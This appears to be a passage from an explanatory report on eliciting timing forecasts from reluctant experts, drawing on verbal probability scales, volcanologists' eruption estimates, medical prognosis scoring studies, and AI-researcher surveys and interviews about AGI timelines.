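Fewer than half the people with a link to the table opened it. When the range appeared in brackets beside the word, 82% of readers' best estimates fell inside the official range, compared with 59% when readers had no guidance. So a forecaster should write "unlikely (20–45%)" every time and not rely on a key at the back of the report. If the expert has refused to put a number on her forecast, the forecaster needs her permission to add the range.

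"Unlikely" matched the official range worst of the four terms. Readers' best estimates averaged 29% when they saw it in a sentence and 22% when they saw it alone, both in the lower half of the official range. An expert who says "unlikely" and means 40% will probably sound more sceptical than she is. At the ends of the scale readers err the other way, taking "almost no chance" to mean more than the official 1% to 5%.

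Another approach is to build the scale from what readers already take the words to mean. Ho and colleagues used American readers' interpretations of the IPCC's terms, and set the boundary between neighbouring terms where people were equally likely to have meant either one. "Very likely" then began at 65% or 75%, depending on the method, rather than at the IPCC's 90%. When they checked the new ranges against answers from British and Australian readers, 40% to 50% of best estimates fell inside them, compared with about a quarter for the IPCC's ranges. This is an improvement, but at least half the estimates still fell outside.

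No scale can do much better without numbers beside the words, because the same word means different things in different sentences. American weather forecasters learn a fixed scale for rain, on which "chance" means 30% to 50%. Yet in a study that Budescu and Wallsten describe, forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% on average when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18% when it referred to a flu jab having life-threatening effects. People seem to adjust a word's meaning to how common they think the event is. Someone who thinks AGI is science fiction will probably take "there's a chance of AGI by 2035" to mean a lower probability than somebody who works at an AI company would.

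Readers also tend to interpret other people's likelihood words as closer to 50% than the speakers intended. In a study of volcanic crises, Doyle, McClure and colleagues gave people an eruption forecast and asked whether they would evacuate an imaginary town. Fewer chose to evacuate when the forecast used words than when it used numbers.

### What volcanologists would answer

Volcanologists face much the same problem as AI forecasters, since governments want to know when something will happen and the scientists are often very unsure. In *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017) asked 95 scientists at volcano observatories how likely a major eruption of the volcano they worked on was in the next 3, 30 and 300 years. For each period, the scientists marked a seven-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely" and then gave the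 chance as "1 in N". They also gave the number of years within which an eruption was certain, and the number within which it had at least a 50:50 chance.

All 95 experts used the seven-point scale, but 21 gave no "1 in N" estimate, and some of them explained that the uncertainty was too high. This is good evidence that a scale can get answers from experts who refuse to give numbers, but weaker evidence about words, because only the two ends of the scale were labelled with words.

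The answers on the scale were hard to compare because scientists who had marked the same low point for eruptions in the next three years gave chances that differed by several orders of magnitude. As an invented example, a "2" might mean 1 in 100 to one scientist and 1 in 10,000 to another. A government might reasonably plan for the larger chance and ignore the smaller.

Nine of the 95 gave years but no chances, even though one of the questions about years specified a 50:50 chance. They may have found it easier to accept a probability in the question than to come up with one. A fixed-probability question might therefore suit some AI experts who won't fill in a percentage, though for HLMI it has tended to produce earlier dates than a fixed-year question.

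Of the 70 scientists whose answers Donovan and colleagues could compare, 50 contradicted themselves at least once. Eighteen scientists named a longer wait for a 50:50 chance of an eruption than for certainty of one. About ten gave a higher chance for the next 3 years than for the next 30, which is impossible if the 30 years include the first three. Half of these contradictions also appeared on the seven-point scale, so the use of numbers wasn't the only cause. Donovan and colleagues suspect that some scientists took "within the next 30 years" to leave out the eruption they expected in the first three.

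An AI expert could make the same mistake with "by 2045" if she has just answered a question about 2030. The forecaster can prevent it by asking about "any time from today to the end of 2045, including the years before 2030".

### "Soon", "decades away" and "not in my lifetime"

A time word such as "soon" leaves the deadline vague, which is a different problem from leaving the likelihood vague. Budescu and Wallsten point out that it would be strange for a weather forecaster to announce a 70% chance that noon will be "warm", because nobody has said which temperatures count as warm. "A 70% chance that AGI will come soon" has the same fault, so the forecaster should define "soon" before estimating the likelihood.

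"Soon" presumably depends on context as much as "chance" does. An expert might use it for a new chip due next spring and for an AGI she expects in fifteen years. The forecaster can put numbers on it, as Wintle and colleagues did for "unlikely", by asking for the earliest, latest and most typical year the expert would call "soon" for this event. If she says 2040 would be too late to call "soon", the forecaster has a deadline of 2039.

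"Decades away" naturally implies at least about twenty years, but it doesn't show how firmly the expert rules out anything earlier. The forecaster can find out by asking for a likelihood word for those twenty years. "Very unlikely before 2046" and "unlikely before 2046" would lead to quite different plans.

The deadline implied by "not in my lifetime" depends on the speaker's age. A 35-year-old who says it means roughly the next fifty years, and a 70-year-old means the next fifteen or so. The younger expert is making a much bolder claim, although a newspaper would probably quote the two as if they agreed. Asking each expert which year they had in mind removes the ambiguity.

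In research on eruption forecasts, Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011) surveyed scientists and non-scientists about the numbers they attach to probability phrases, and about how likely an event seems across a window of several days (*The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*). According to Donovan and colleagues, Doyle's work showed that people's estimates for longer periods were biased because they anchored on the shorter ones. This is a reason to ask about the most important date first.

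### From a word to a date

Suppose an expert says in 2026 that AGI is "unlikely within ten years", where "unlikely" means a 20% to 45% chance, as in Directive 203. A forecaster can't get the expert's 50% date from this answer alone. The forecaster also has to assume something about the other years, most simply that the chance is the same every year until AGI arrives.

Let q be that yearly chance and p the probability within ten years. The event fails to happen in all ten years with probability (1 − q)^10, so

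1 − p = (1 − q)^10

The median wait, m, is the time after which the event is as likely as not to have happened:

(1 − q)^m = 0.5, which gives m = 10 × ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p)

If p is 20%, the yearly chance is 2.2% and the median wait is 31 years. If p is 45%, the yearly chance is 5.8% and the median wait is 12 years. The expert's one word therefore allows a 50% date anywhere from 2038 to 2057. Here are the results for other terms.

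| Likelihood within ten years | Probability | Median wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 690 to 135 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 135 to 31 |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 31 to 12 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 12 to 9 |
| Likely | 55–80% | 9 to 4 |

The same assumption can be used to convert a probability for a short period into one for a longer period. About fifteen of the volcanologists multiplied their three-year chance by ten to get the chance for 30 years. With a constant yearly chance, this is nearly right for small probabilities, since 1 in 1,000 over three years becomes just under 1 in 100 over 30 years. It is too high for larger ones. A chance of 1 in 10 over three years becomes 65% over 30 years, but multiplying by ten gives 100%.

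A constant yearly chance is a strange thing to believe about AGI, though it may be reasonable for a volcano that erupts at random. It means that thirty years of research would not change the chance of AGI arriving in the next year, whether that research failed or made a great deal of progress. It also makes next year the most likely year for AGI to arrive, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived already. An expert who thinks that two or three breakthroughs have to come first would consider AGI much less likely to arrive next year than in 2040.

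Suppose instead that her yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily. The formula for the median wait becomes

m = 10 × √(ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p))

and "unlikely within ten years" now gives a wait of 18 to 11 years. The early end hardly moves, but the late end comes forward by 13 years. The assumption can also invent a date that the expert doesn't have. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance within ten years and a 60% chance of never arriving has no 50% date at all, yet the constant-chance formula gives her one in 2057.

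For these reasons the forecaster shouldn't publish a converted date as the expert's own. She can instead tell the expert that the answer might put the 50% date between 2038 and 2057, and ask whether that sounds right. Better still, she can ask the expert for a likelihood word for a second deadline. If the expert says "unlikely" for the end of 2036 and "likely" for the end of 2050, and accepts Directive 203's ranges for both words, the expert's 50% date falls between those deadlines, whatever the expert believes about the years in between.

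## Dates, probabilities and yes-or-no answers compared in medical prognosis

Doctors who care for dying patients make timing judgements every week and usually learn within months whether they were right. Researchers have asked some of these doctors for judgements about the same patients in several formats, then compared the answers with the dates of death. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be checked this way. The medical studies reach different conclusions about which format is most accurate, largely because they use different scoring methods.

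### Three questions about one patient

A doctor can estimate how long a patient will live, for example 40 days. She can give the probability that the patient will be alive on a certain date, which is a fixed-year question with days or months in place of years. Or she can answer yes or no to the surprise question, which is whether she would be surprised if the patient died within a stated period, often 12 months.

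The surprise question began as a way to find patients who might need palliative care, which aims at comfort and quality of life. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* that it asks whether death is possible, not whether it is likely, because doctors tend to overestimate survival. Researchers nevertheless score the answer as a prediction. "I wouldn't be surprised" counts as correct if the patient dies within the specified period, and "I would be surprised" if the patient lives. A doctor who meant only that death was possible is therefore marked wrong if the patient survives.

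A predicted survival time is almost never exactly right, so researchers usually accept an error of up to a third. Probabilities are harder to score, because if a doctor gives a patient a 60% chance of survival and the patient lives, someone has to decide whether to count the prediction as correct.

### When 50% is always wrong

Doctors at Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai compared all three formats in a study published in 2025. They followed 160 patients with advanced cancers of the liver, pancreas, gallbladder or bile ducts, none of whom was having treatment against the cancer. Three palliative care physicians, chosen at random from a group of seven, made forecasts for each patient. Within 90 days, 134 patients had died.

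The last two columns below show how many of the probabilities were between 40% and 60%, and how often the others were right.

| Days ahead | Survival times right | Probabilities right | Surprise question right | Probabilities of 40–60% | Other probabilities right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83.5% | 65.4% | 89.5% | 28.1% | 91% |
| 30 | 58.9% | 24.2% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 70% |
| 60 | 64.1% | 56.9% | 75.8% | 36.6% | 90% |
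| 90 | 86.5% | 86.3% | 93.4% | 9.8% | 96% |

The surprise question scored highest at every date, and the Mumbai team recommends it. But the team's scoring rule greatly lowered the scores for probabilities. It counted a 70% or higher chance of survival as right if the patient lived, and a 30% or lower chance as right if the patient died. It counted anything from 40% to 60% as wrong whether the patient lived or died.

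At 30 days, 65.4% of the probabilities were in that band, so at most 34.6% could have been right. 24.2% were right, which is about 70% of those outside the band. When the doctors committed to one side, they were right about as often as with the surprise question.

That doesn't prove the two formats equally good. The doctors probably gave clearly high or low probabilities for the patients whose outlook was clearest, whereas the surprise question required a yes or no for every patient. If half of the middling answers at 30 days had leaned the right way, counting those as right would raise the score for probabilities to 24.2 + 65.4 ÷ 2 = 56.9%, still below the surprise question's 70.6%. So the scoring rule may account for most of the gap at 30 days, but not necessarily all of it.

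The rule also rewards doctors for exaggerating. If a doctor believes that a patient has a 50% chance of living, the honest answer is certain to be wrong, but she would be right half the time if she said 70%. The Brier score has the opposite effect. Her honest 50% scores 0.25, and a false 70% would on average score

0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29

which is worse.

*How accurate is clinical prognostication by oncologists during routine practice* (Kupf, Thanner and colleagues, 2024) scored percentages more generously. It studied 18 doctors and 736 patients with cancer, including blood cancers, at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany. In one part of the study, doctors gave 800 probabilities that a patient would be alive in six months. An answer of 50% or more counted as a prediction of survival, and 40% or less as a prediction of death. By this rule, 83.1% were right, almost the same as the 84.3%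 for yes-or-no answers in the same month.

About four-fifths of those 800 probabilities were outside the 40% to 60% band, and 89.9% of those were right. Under the Mumbai rule, the same answers from the Regensburg doctors would therefore have scored about 73%, which is ten percentage points below their actual score and well below the score for the yes-or-no format.

Percentages also include information that a yes-or-no answer omits. The Regensburg doctors gave 27 answers of 0% and 53 of 100%, and all 80 were right. Of the patients they put at 50%, roughly half died. A family deciding whether to postpone a wedding would want to know which group their relative was in.

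### What a fixed answer would score

A doctor who predicts "alive" for every patient will look accurate if few die. The Mumbai results are detailed enough to calculate how many patients had died by each date, and so what the better of the two fixed answers, "alive" or "dead" for every patient, would have scored.

| Days ahead | Had died | Best fixed answer | Its score | Surprise question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
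| 7 | 12% | "Alive" | 88% | 89.5% |
| 30 | 50% | Either | 50% | 70.6% |
| 60 | 74% | "Dead" | 74% | 75.8% |
| 90 | 88% | "Dead" | 88% | 93.4% |

Doctors' answers to the surprise question were least accurate at 30 days, but that is also where they improved most on the fixed answer, by about 20 percentage points compared with only about two at 7 and 60 days. Their survival time estimates were less accurate than the fixed answer at 7 days. The estimates were right 83.5% of the time but identified only about one of the 19 patients who died that week.

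The largest reviews of the surprise question have the same problem. Gupta and colleagues pooled 56 groups of patients, 68,829 people in total, and found an accuracy of 71%. In 37 of those groups, no more than 23% of the patients died, so a doctor who always predicted survival would have been right at least 77% of the time in each, but would have identified nobody who needed palliative care. The actual doctors identified 69% of the patients who died but also raised many false alarms, which may be a worthwhile trade-off for a screening test.

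False alarms make up a larger share of warnings when deaths are rarer. Van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues (2022), in *The utility of the surprise question*, pooled 59 studies and estimated that doctors say "not surprised" about 71.4% of the patients who die and 26% of those who live. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 patients were going to die, doctors would say "not surprised" about 36 of them and about 247 of the 950 who would live. Only 36 of those 283 patients, or about 13%, would die. If 250 of the 1,000 were going to die, the share of "not surprised" patients who died would rise to 48%.

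"I would be surprised" is the more reliable answer, partly because most patients survive. When 5% of patients die, 98% of those whose deaths would have surprised their doctors survive, compared with 95% of all patients.

### Within a third of the right date

Doctors' predictions of survival time do poorly on the usual test, which allows an error of a third. The share that passed was 40.3% in Mumbai and 25.9% in Regensburg, and *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* gives 35% for a Japanese study of 2,036 patients. These low rates don't necessarily mean that doctors can't predict dates.

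Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked cancer specialists in Sydney to imagine a group of patients like the one they had just seen and estimate how long 90% (the worst case), 50% and 10% (the best case) of the group would survive. These are fixed-probability questions, like the ones AI Impacts puts to researchers. The answers for 102 patients were well calibrated. Half of the patients lived at least as long as the 50% time, 10% died before the worst-case time, and 17% outlived the best-case time, where the ideal for each of the last two is 10%. Yet only 29% of the 50% times were within a third of the patient's actual survival time.

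Both results can hold because survival times vary enormously even among similar patients. In Sydney they nearly followed an exponential curve, in which the number of survivors halves over each equal period. Suppose a doctor correctly gives m as the median survival for such a group. Her forecast passes the test if the patient's actual survival is between m ÷ 1.33 and m ÷ 0.67, or about 0.75m to 1.49m. The chance of that is

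2^(−0.75) − 2^(−1.49) ≈ 0.59 − 0.36 ≈ 24%

So a doctor who knew the curve perfectly, but nothing else about the patient, would fail the test three times out of four. The test therefore can't show whether the Regensburg doctors' 25.9% reflects poor judgement or good judgement of something very variable.

Stockler and colleagues recommend giving the patient a range from half the median survival time to double it. In their study, 61% of patients died within that range. A doctor who expects a median of 10 months would say "5 to 20 months", which leaves more room on the late side because survival times are skewed.

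The one-third test also helps explain why studies disagree about probabilities. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* describes a 2011 study in which Hui and colleagues asked doctors and nurses for the approximate probability that a patient would be alive at seven dates, from 24 hours to six months ahead. The researchers scored the answers by the 70% and 30% rule that the Mumbai team later used, and probabilities were more accurate than survival times at every date. Perez-Cruz and colleagues found the same in 2014 among patients with advanced cancer in their last days. In Mumbai, however, survival times were more accurate than probabilities at all four dates.

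But Hui and colleagues compared the probabilities with exact survival times, whereas the Mumbai figures by date treat each survival time as a yes-or-no forecast. An estimate of 40 days becomes "alive at day 30", which is a much easier test. On the one-third test, the Mumbai survival times score 40.3%. The probabilities score higher than that at 7, 60 and 90 days, and lower only at 30 days, when most of them were in the forbidden band. Much of the conflict between the studies disappears when both use the same test for survival times.

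British doctors were right more often when they predicted death within three weeks than when they predicted it in the third week specifically. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022), doctors predicted that 99 patients would die in the third week, and 11 of them did. They expected 335 to die at some point in the first three weeks, and 226 of them (67%) did. Families and hospices mostly need to know whether a patient will die within a given period.

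### Deadlines near and far

In a study of 1,833 patients with incurable cancer in England and Wales, Stone and colleagues also asked for probabilities and marked them with the Brier score. The fourth column below shows the score a doctor would have got by giving every patient the percentage in the second column.

| Days ahead | Patients still alive | Doctors' Brier score | Score for the base rate | Improvement |
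|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86.3% | 0.070 | 0.118 | 41% |
| 15 | 75.0% | 0.129 | 0.188 | 31% |
| 30 | 60.3% | 0.169 | 0.239 | 29% |
| 60 | 43.2% | 0.183 | 0.245 | 25% |

The doctors' errors look more than twice as bad at 60 days as at 7, partly because most patients live for another week, which makes the nearer date easy for anyone to predict. The doctors' advantage over the base rate falls less sharply, from 41% at 7 days to 25% at 60.

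Predicting whether a patient will die within a given period isn't always harder when the period is longer. The hardest date to judge is often the one by which about half of the patients will have died. *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, which used urgent care records of people with various illnesses, found that doctors were good at recognising patients who would die within 14 days and those who would live for more than a year, but had more trouble with "weeks" and "months". Gupta and colleagues found that doctors answering the surprise question caught about 70% of deaths, whether the period was shorter than a year, a year or longer.

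The choice of date can therefore change which format scores better. At that middle date, an honest doctor will give many probabilities near 50%, and she will score worse for them under a rule like Mumbai's. Close to the start or the end, she can say 90% or 10% with very little effect on her score. Hui and colleagues began at 24 hours, when nearly everybody was probably still alive, and this may also have improved the scores for probabilities in their study.

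### Training doctors to predict

Kupf and colleagues ran the Regensburg study mainly to make doctors better at prognosis. They collected forecasts whenever a patient left hospital in April, June and September 2019. In April the doctors relied on experience. Before June they received a lecture and a brochure of survival figures for the 21 most common cancers on their wards. The lecture taught them to start from the figures for similar patients and then adjust for the individual patient. They received the same training again before September.

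| Six-month answers right | April | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors | 72.6% | 74.0% | 84.3% |
| Doctors in training | 60.7% | 63.2% | 81.1% |
| Specialists | 75.7% | 77.0% | 85.6% |

The improvement is impressive, especially among the junior doctors, but training wasn't the only change. From June the question was whether the patient was more likely than not to be alive in six months, with no mention of surprise. The new wording removes an ambiguity and matches how researchers score the answer. In September the doctors also had to give a percentage, which may have made them think harder about the yes-or-no answer.

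The new wording can't easily explain the whole gain, since accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points when it was introduced. The second round of training may have raised accuracy, or the September patients may have been easier to judge, but without an untrained group in September to compare with, we can't tell. The electronic prognosis tools that the doctors received before September are an unlikely cause, because they covered only about a third of the patients and were right 70.2% of the time on their own.

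These percentages should also be compared with the accuracy of always answering "alive". By March 2023, 410 of the 736 patients had died, half of them within about nine months of the forecast, so at least 72% were alive at six months. However, the accuracy figures count forecasts, and patients who kept returning to hospital count more than once. Counted by forecast, always answering "alive" would have been right at least 65% of the time, and possibly much more often. The untrained junior doctors, at 60.7%, probably did worse than that, and the trained doctors, at 84.3%, probably did better, but by less than it appears.

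Training hardly improved estimates of survival time. The share of estimates within a third of the true time rose from 23.6% to 28.0%, which could easily be chance. Kupf and colleagues conclude that doctors can't usefully predict an individual's survival beyond about a year. They may be right, but this test can't easily show it, because even a perfect forecaster might fail it most of the time. They could also score these estimates only for patients who had died, which leaves out the people who lived longest.

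### How unlikely is surprising?

Doctors' yes-or-no answers to the surprise question, which asks whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a given period, are easy to compare only if the doctors mean the same thing by "surprised". White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2021), in *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*, tested whether they do with 250 general practitioners (GPs) in six European countries. Each GP read up to 20 descriptions of invented patients, answered the surprise question for the next 12 months, and gave a probability of death.

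The researchers ordered each GP's answers by probability and looked for the point above which the GP always said "not surprised". The average threshold was 49.8%, about where death becomes more likely than not, but GPs varied widely, with the middle half between 30% and 65%. National averages ranged from 40.6% in the Netherlands to 57.0% in Italy, so a Dutch GP and an Italian GP could agree that a patient had a 50% chance of dying and give opposite answers.

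About 55% of GPs also contradicted themselves at least once, for example by saying they would not be surprised by a death they had rated 35% likely but would be surprised by one they had rated 45% likely. The 55% is a share of GPs, but it is sometimes misreported as a share of answers, which would mean far more inconsistency. The range of probabilities over which a GP's answers were inconsistent averaged 17 percentage points, and nearly half of the GPs had no such range.

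White and colleagues suggest that GPs may answer partly according to whether they think the patient needs palliative care, so the inconsistency isn't necessarily due to carelessness. A doctor might reasonably say "not surprised" about a frail patient with a 35% risk of dying because she wants somebody to visit him.

A forecaster can estimate how improbable an event must be to surprise an expert without asking her for a percentage. The forecaster can ask whether rolling a six with one die would surprise her, and whether rolling two in a row would. If only the second would, her threshold is between 1 in 36 and 1 in 6. If she then says that an event by 2035 wouldn't surprise her, she isn't saying it is likely, and her answer shouldn't be scored as if she were.

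### From patients to one-off events

The Regensburg brochure could give the doctors survival figures because thousands of people had already had each disease. A doctor who is too optimistic about pancreatic cancer will also soon see another patient with it and can correct herself. An AI researcher forecasting AGI, a one-off event, has no such figures and little such feedback, so there is little reason to expect two lectures to improve her forecasts by ten percentage points.

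Her record could also look much better than it is. Someone who has said every year since 2016 that she would be surprised if HLMI arrived within 12 months has been right each time, but so has anyone who gave the same answer without thinking. With patients, a fixed answer is eventually wrong about somebody, and a researcher can measure how much more accurate the doctor is. With an event that happens at most once, "not yet" is right every time until the event happens, so until then nobody can be shown to do better than the fixed answer.

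These studies also don't show what happens when an expert who refuses numbers gets a yes-or-no question instead. Most of the doctors who took part were willing to use percentages. The closest thing to refusal was in Sydney, where the specialists recorded estimates for only 102 of 205 eligible patients. Stockler and colleagues didn't investigate why, but they suspect that the missing patients were harder to judge. If experts on other subjects also skip the hard cases, their answers will make any format look better than it is.

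The lessons about scoring apply outside medicine because they are arithmetic. A rule that counts a forecast of 50% as wrong will make probabilities look bad for any event whose outcome is uncertain, and a forecast of an exact year will nearly always be wrong.

The Mumbai team also asks about several dates. An expert who won't give a percentage can say whether she would be surprised if an event happened by 2030, by 2040 or by 2060. If 2030 would surprise her but 2040 would not, the forecaster learns roughly when she starts to find the event plausible. Asking only about next year would tell the forecaster very little, because almost everyone would give the same answer.

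## Asking AI researchers about scenarios, obstacles and progress

AI researchers have answered plenty of qualitative questions about the future, but few were about when anything would happen. In surveys, they have judged whether today's methods can lead to AGI, which of three futures 2030 will resemble, and how far a field has come in twenty years. In interviews, they have described the obstacles. People who distrust probabilities often find such questions easier. Readers are quick to turn the answers into dates, but this nearly always requires an assumption that the expert hasn't made.

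### Agreeing or disagreeing with a statement

In 2016 Etzioni polled only AAAI fellows. For a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed its whole community and got 475 responses. Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. AAAI asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" (roughly, giving them more data and computing power) would produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

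It is tempting to conclude that three-quarters of AI researchers think AGI is a long way off. But the question was about a method, and AGI could also come from a new one. Suppose two researchers both see a 10% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2040, so both answer "very unlikely". If scaling fails, one of them gives new ideas a 60% chance of getting there by 2040, and the other gives them 5%. Their probabilities of AGI by 2040 are

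0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%

The survey would count them as agreeing. The opposite answer doesn't give a date either, since a researcher may believe that scaling will work but that nobody will be able to afford enough computers until 2070.

The statement is also hard to prove wrong, because "current approaches" meant whatever each respondent had in mind when they filled in the survey. If a company builds AGI by combining a language model with several other techniques, some respondents will say it scaled up a current approach and others will say it found a new one.

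The 76% probably doesn't describe all 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If as many people answered the AGI questions as the reasoning ones, 76% would be about 200 people.

Other answers in the survey are also easy to misread as judgements about timing. Of the people who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a human. A researcher could believe this and still expect somebody to supply the missing techniques next year. The chapter on factual accuracy does mention timing. It reports that most scientists are pessimistic about solving the problem "in the near future", but it doesn't define that phrase.

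A forecaster can get much closer to a date by also asking the researcher what AI would need that scaling won't provide, and whether they would be surprised if somebody found it by 2035.

### Matching 2030 to a scenario

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, each with a deadline of the end of 2030. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published the results that November in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Arvind Narayanan, who together with Kapoor argues against basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe, is one of the report's many co-authors.

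In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It writes good literature reviews but rarely solves a difficult problem in a new way. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, beats any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself.

The Institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, instead of the more obvious question of which scenario 2030 will most resemble. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. But the report and an accompanying post presented the 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario.

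A scenario's expected share of votes is different from its probability of winning. A forecaster who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that it won't be the most popular choice, because the other 77% have only two scenarios to choose from and at least one of those must get 38.5% or more. Other people could give the same answer but hold quite different beliefs.

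| What the forecaster expects | Average share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 23% choose it | 23% | 0% |
| A 23% chance that everyone chooses it, otherwise nobody | 23% | 23% |
| A 40% chance that half choose it and 30% choose "moderate", otherwise 5% choose it | 23% | 40% |

"Rapid" needs more than a third of the votes to win, so with an average share of 23%, its chance of winning could be anywhere from zero to just under 69% (0.23 ÷ ⅓).

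Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared the question to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all will give the same answer, so Bouchard thought that a respondent would have to answer close to 0% or 100%, and neither would be her probability. But the Institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, which is 30% if she sees a 30% chance of an eruption. The share therefore matches the probability when everyone can agree afterwards on what happened, as in the second row of the table. Experts are unlikely to agree as closely on whether AI progress was "moderate" or "rapid".

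The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows what happens when the panel can be wrong. Imagine a respondent who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 49 of 57 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best answer is

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21 panellists, or 37%

which is well above the 23% she believes (titotal gives 20 panellists). Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what it had asked, and at least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, later said that he had misread it.

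Bouchard also objected that there was no option slower than the slow scenario, which includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. A respondent who expected AI to stagnate had to choose "slow" along with people who expected a great deal of progress, and reading that description first may have made fast progress seem normal. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. He is right about the wording, but the description may still have influenced the answers. His second point may be the best evidence against the format, because people who can't agree whether a scenario describes the present will have trouble agreeing in 2030.

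Murphy agreed to add the words "best matching". By 2 December 2025 the Institute had also changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended asking about votes because forecasts can be scored against a vote count but not against an argument about what really happened. Ezra Karger, a co-author, said that even a panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can usefully predict what his colleagues will say. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the report.

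The corrected sentence is accurate, but it can't show which question respondents thought they were answering. titotal would first ask each person for their own probabilities, then for the chance that each scenario gets the most votes, and then for the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it came.

It may still be worth asking reluctant experts how their colleagues will vote. An expert who thinks AGI can't be assigned a probability can answer without contradicting herself, and one who fears being held to a figure may speak more freely about other people's opinions. The forecaster has to report the answer as a prediction about colleagues.

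The same survey also included a question that asked directly for probabilities, using the levels of forecaster Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, like agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. When the Institute repeated the question in spring 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. These probabilities can be added, which gives 35% for level 9 or above. People who expect little from AI can also use the scale, but someone will still have to decide whether AI in 2040 is more like electricity or agriculture.

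Among the experts who answered the question twice, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking the same people again may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

### Interviews about automated AI research

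Interviews are better for learning why people expect what they do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and other firms. They were drawn from 182 people invited, some found through personal contacts and recommendations and others by searching for papers on phrases such as "intelligence explosion". That phrase refers to a self-reinforcing loop in which AI builds better AI. The sample therefore leans towards people who had already thought about the subject.

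The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, which milestones would signal a sudden acceleration, what the risks were, and what governments or companies should do. They didn't ask for a date in any of their 14 main questions, and they don't report anyone refusing to give one. The study therefore can't show why AI researchers decline to name dates, though it contains some clues.

One reason for experts' reluctance is that speculation can damage an academic's reputation. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at an AI company thought that academics feared for their funding. Participants at AI companies, by contrast, described regular conversations about the subject, which their leaders encouraged. According to AAAI, the field learned to avoid speculating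 about the future after several "winters", when interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Anonymity should help an expert who mainly doesn't want to look foolish.

The obstacles that participants named don't imply dates either, because progress can be slow even without a major obstacle, and one breakthrough might remove a major obstacle. Participants named computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. In 15 interviews, they distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles, while people at the companies mostly saw a clear path.

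Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. A person might call a risk urgent while giving it only a 5% chance of happening by 2030, if the consequences would be bad enough or preparing for it would take long enough, so this answer doesn't establish how soon they expect it.

A few participants did volunteer something closer to a date. One company researcher used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that rates AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. He or she assumed that the length of task an AI completes half the time would keep doubling every four months, and thought that 40-hour tasks were perhaps five doublings away:

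5 × 4 months = 20 months

Counting from September 2025, that gives May 2027, or August 2028 if each doubling took seven months. This timing judgement has an event, a date and a stated assumption, and lacks only a likelihood. But the event is a test result, and reaching it wouldn't necessarily mean that AI could do a researcher's job.

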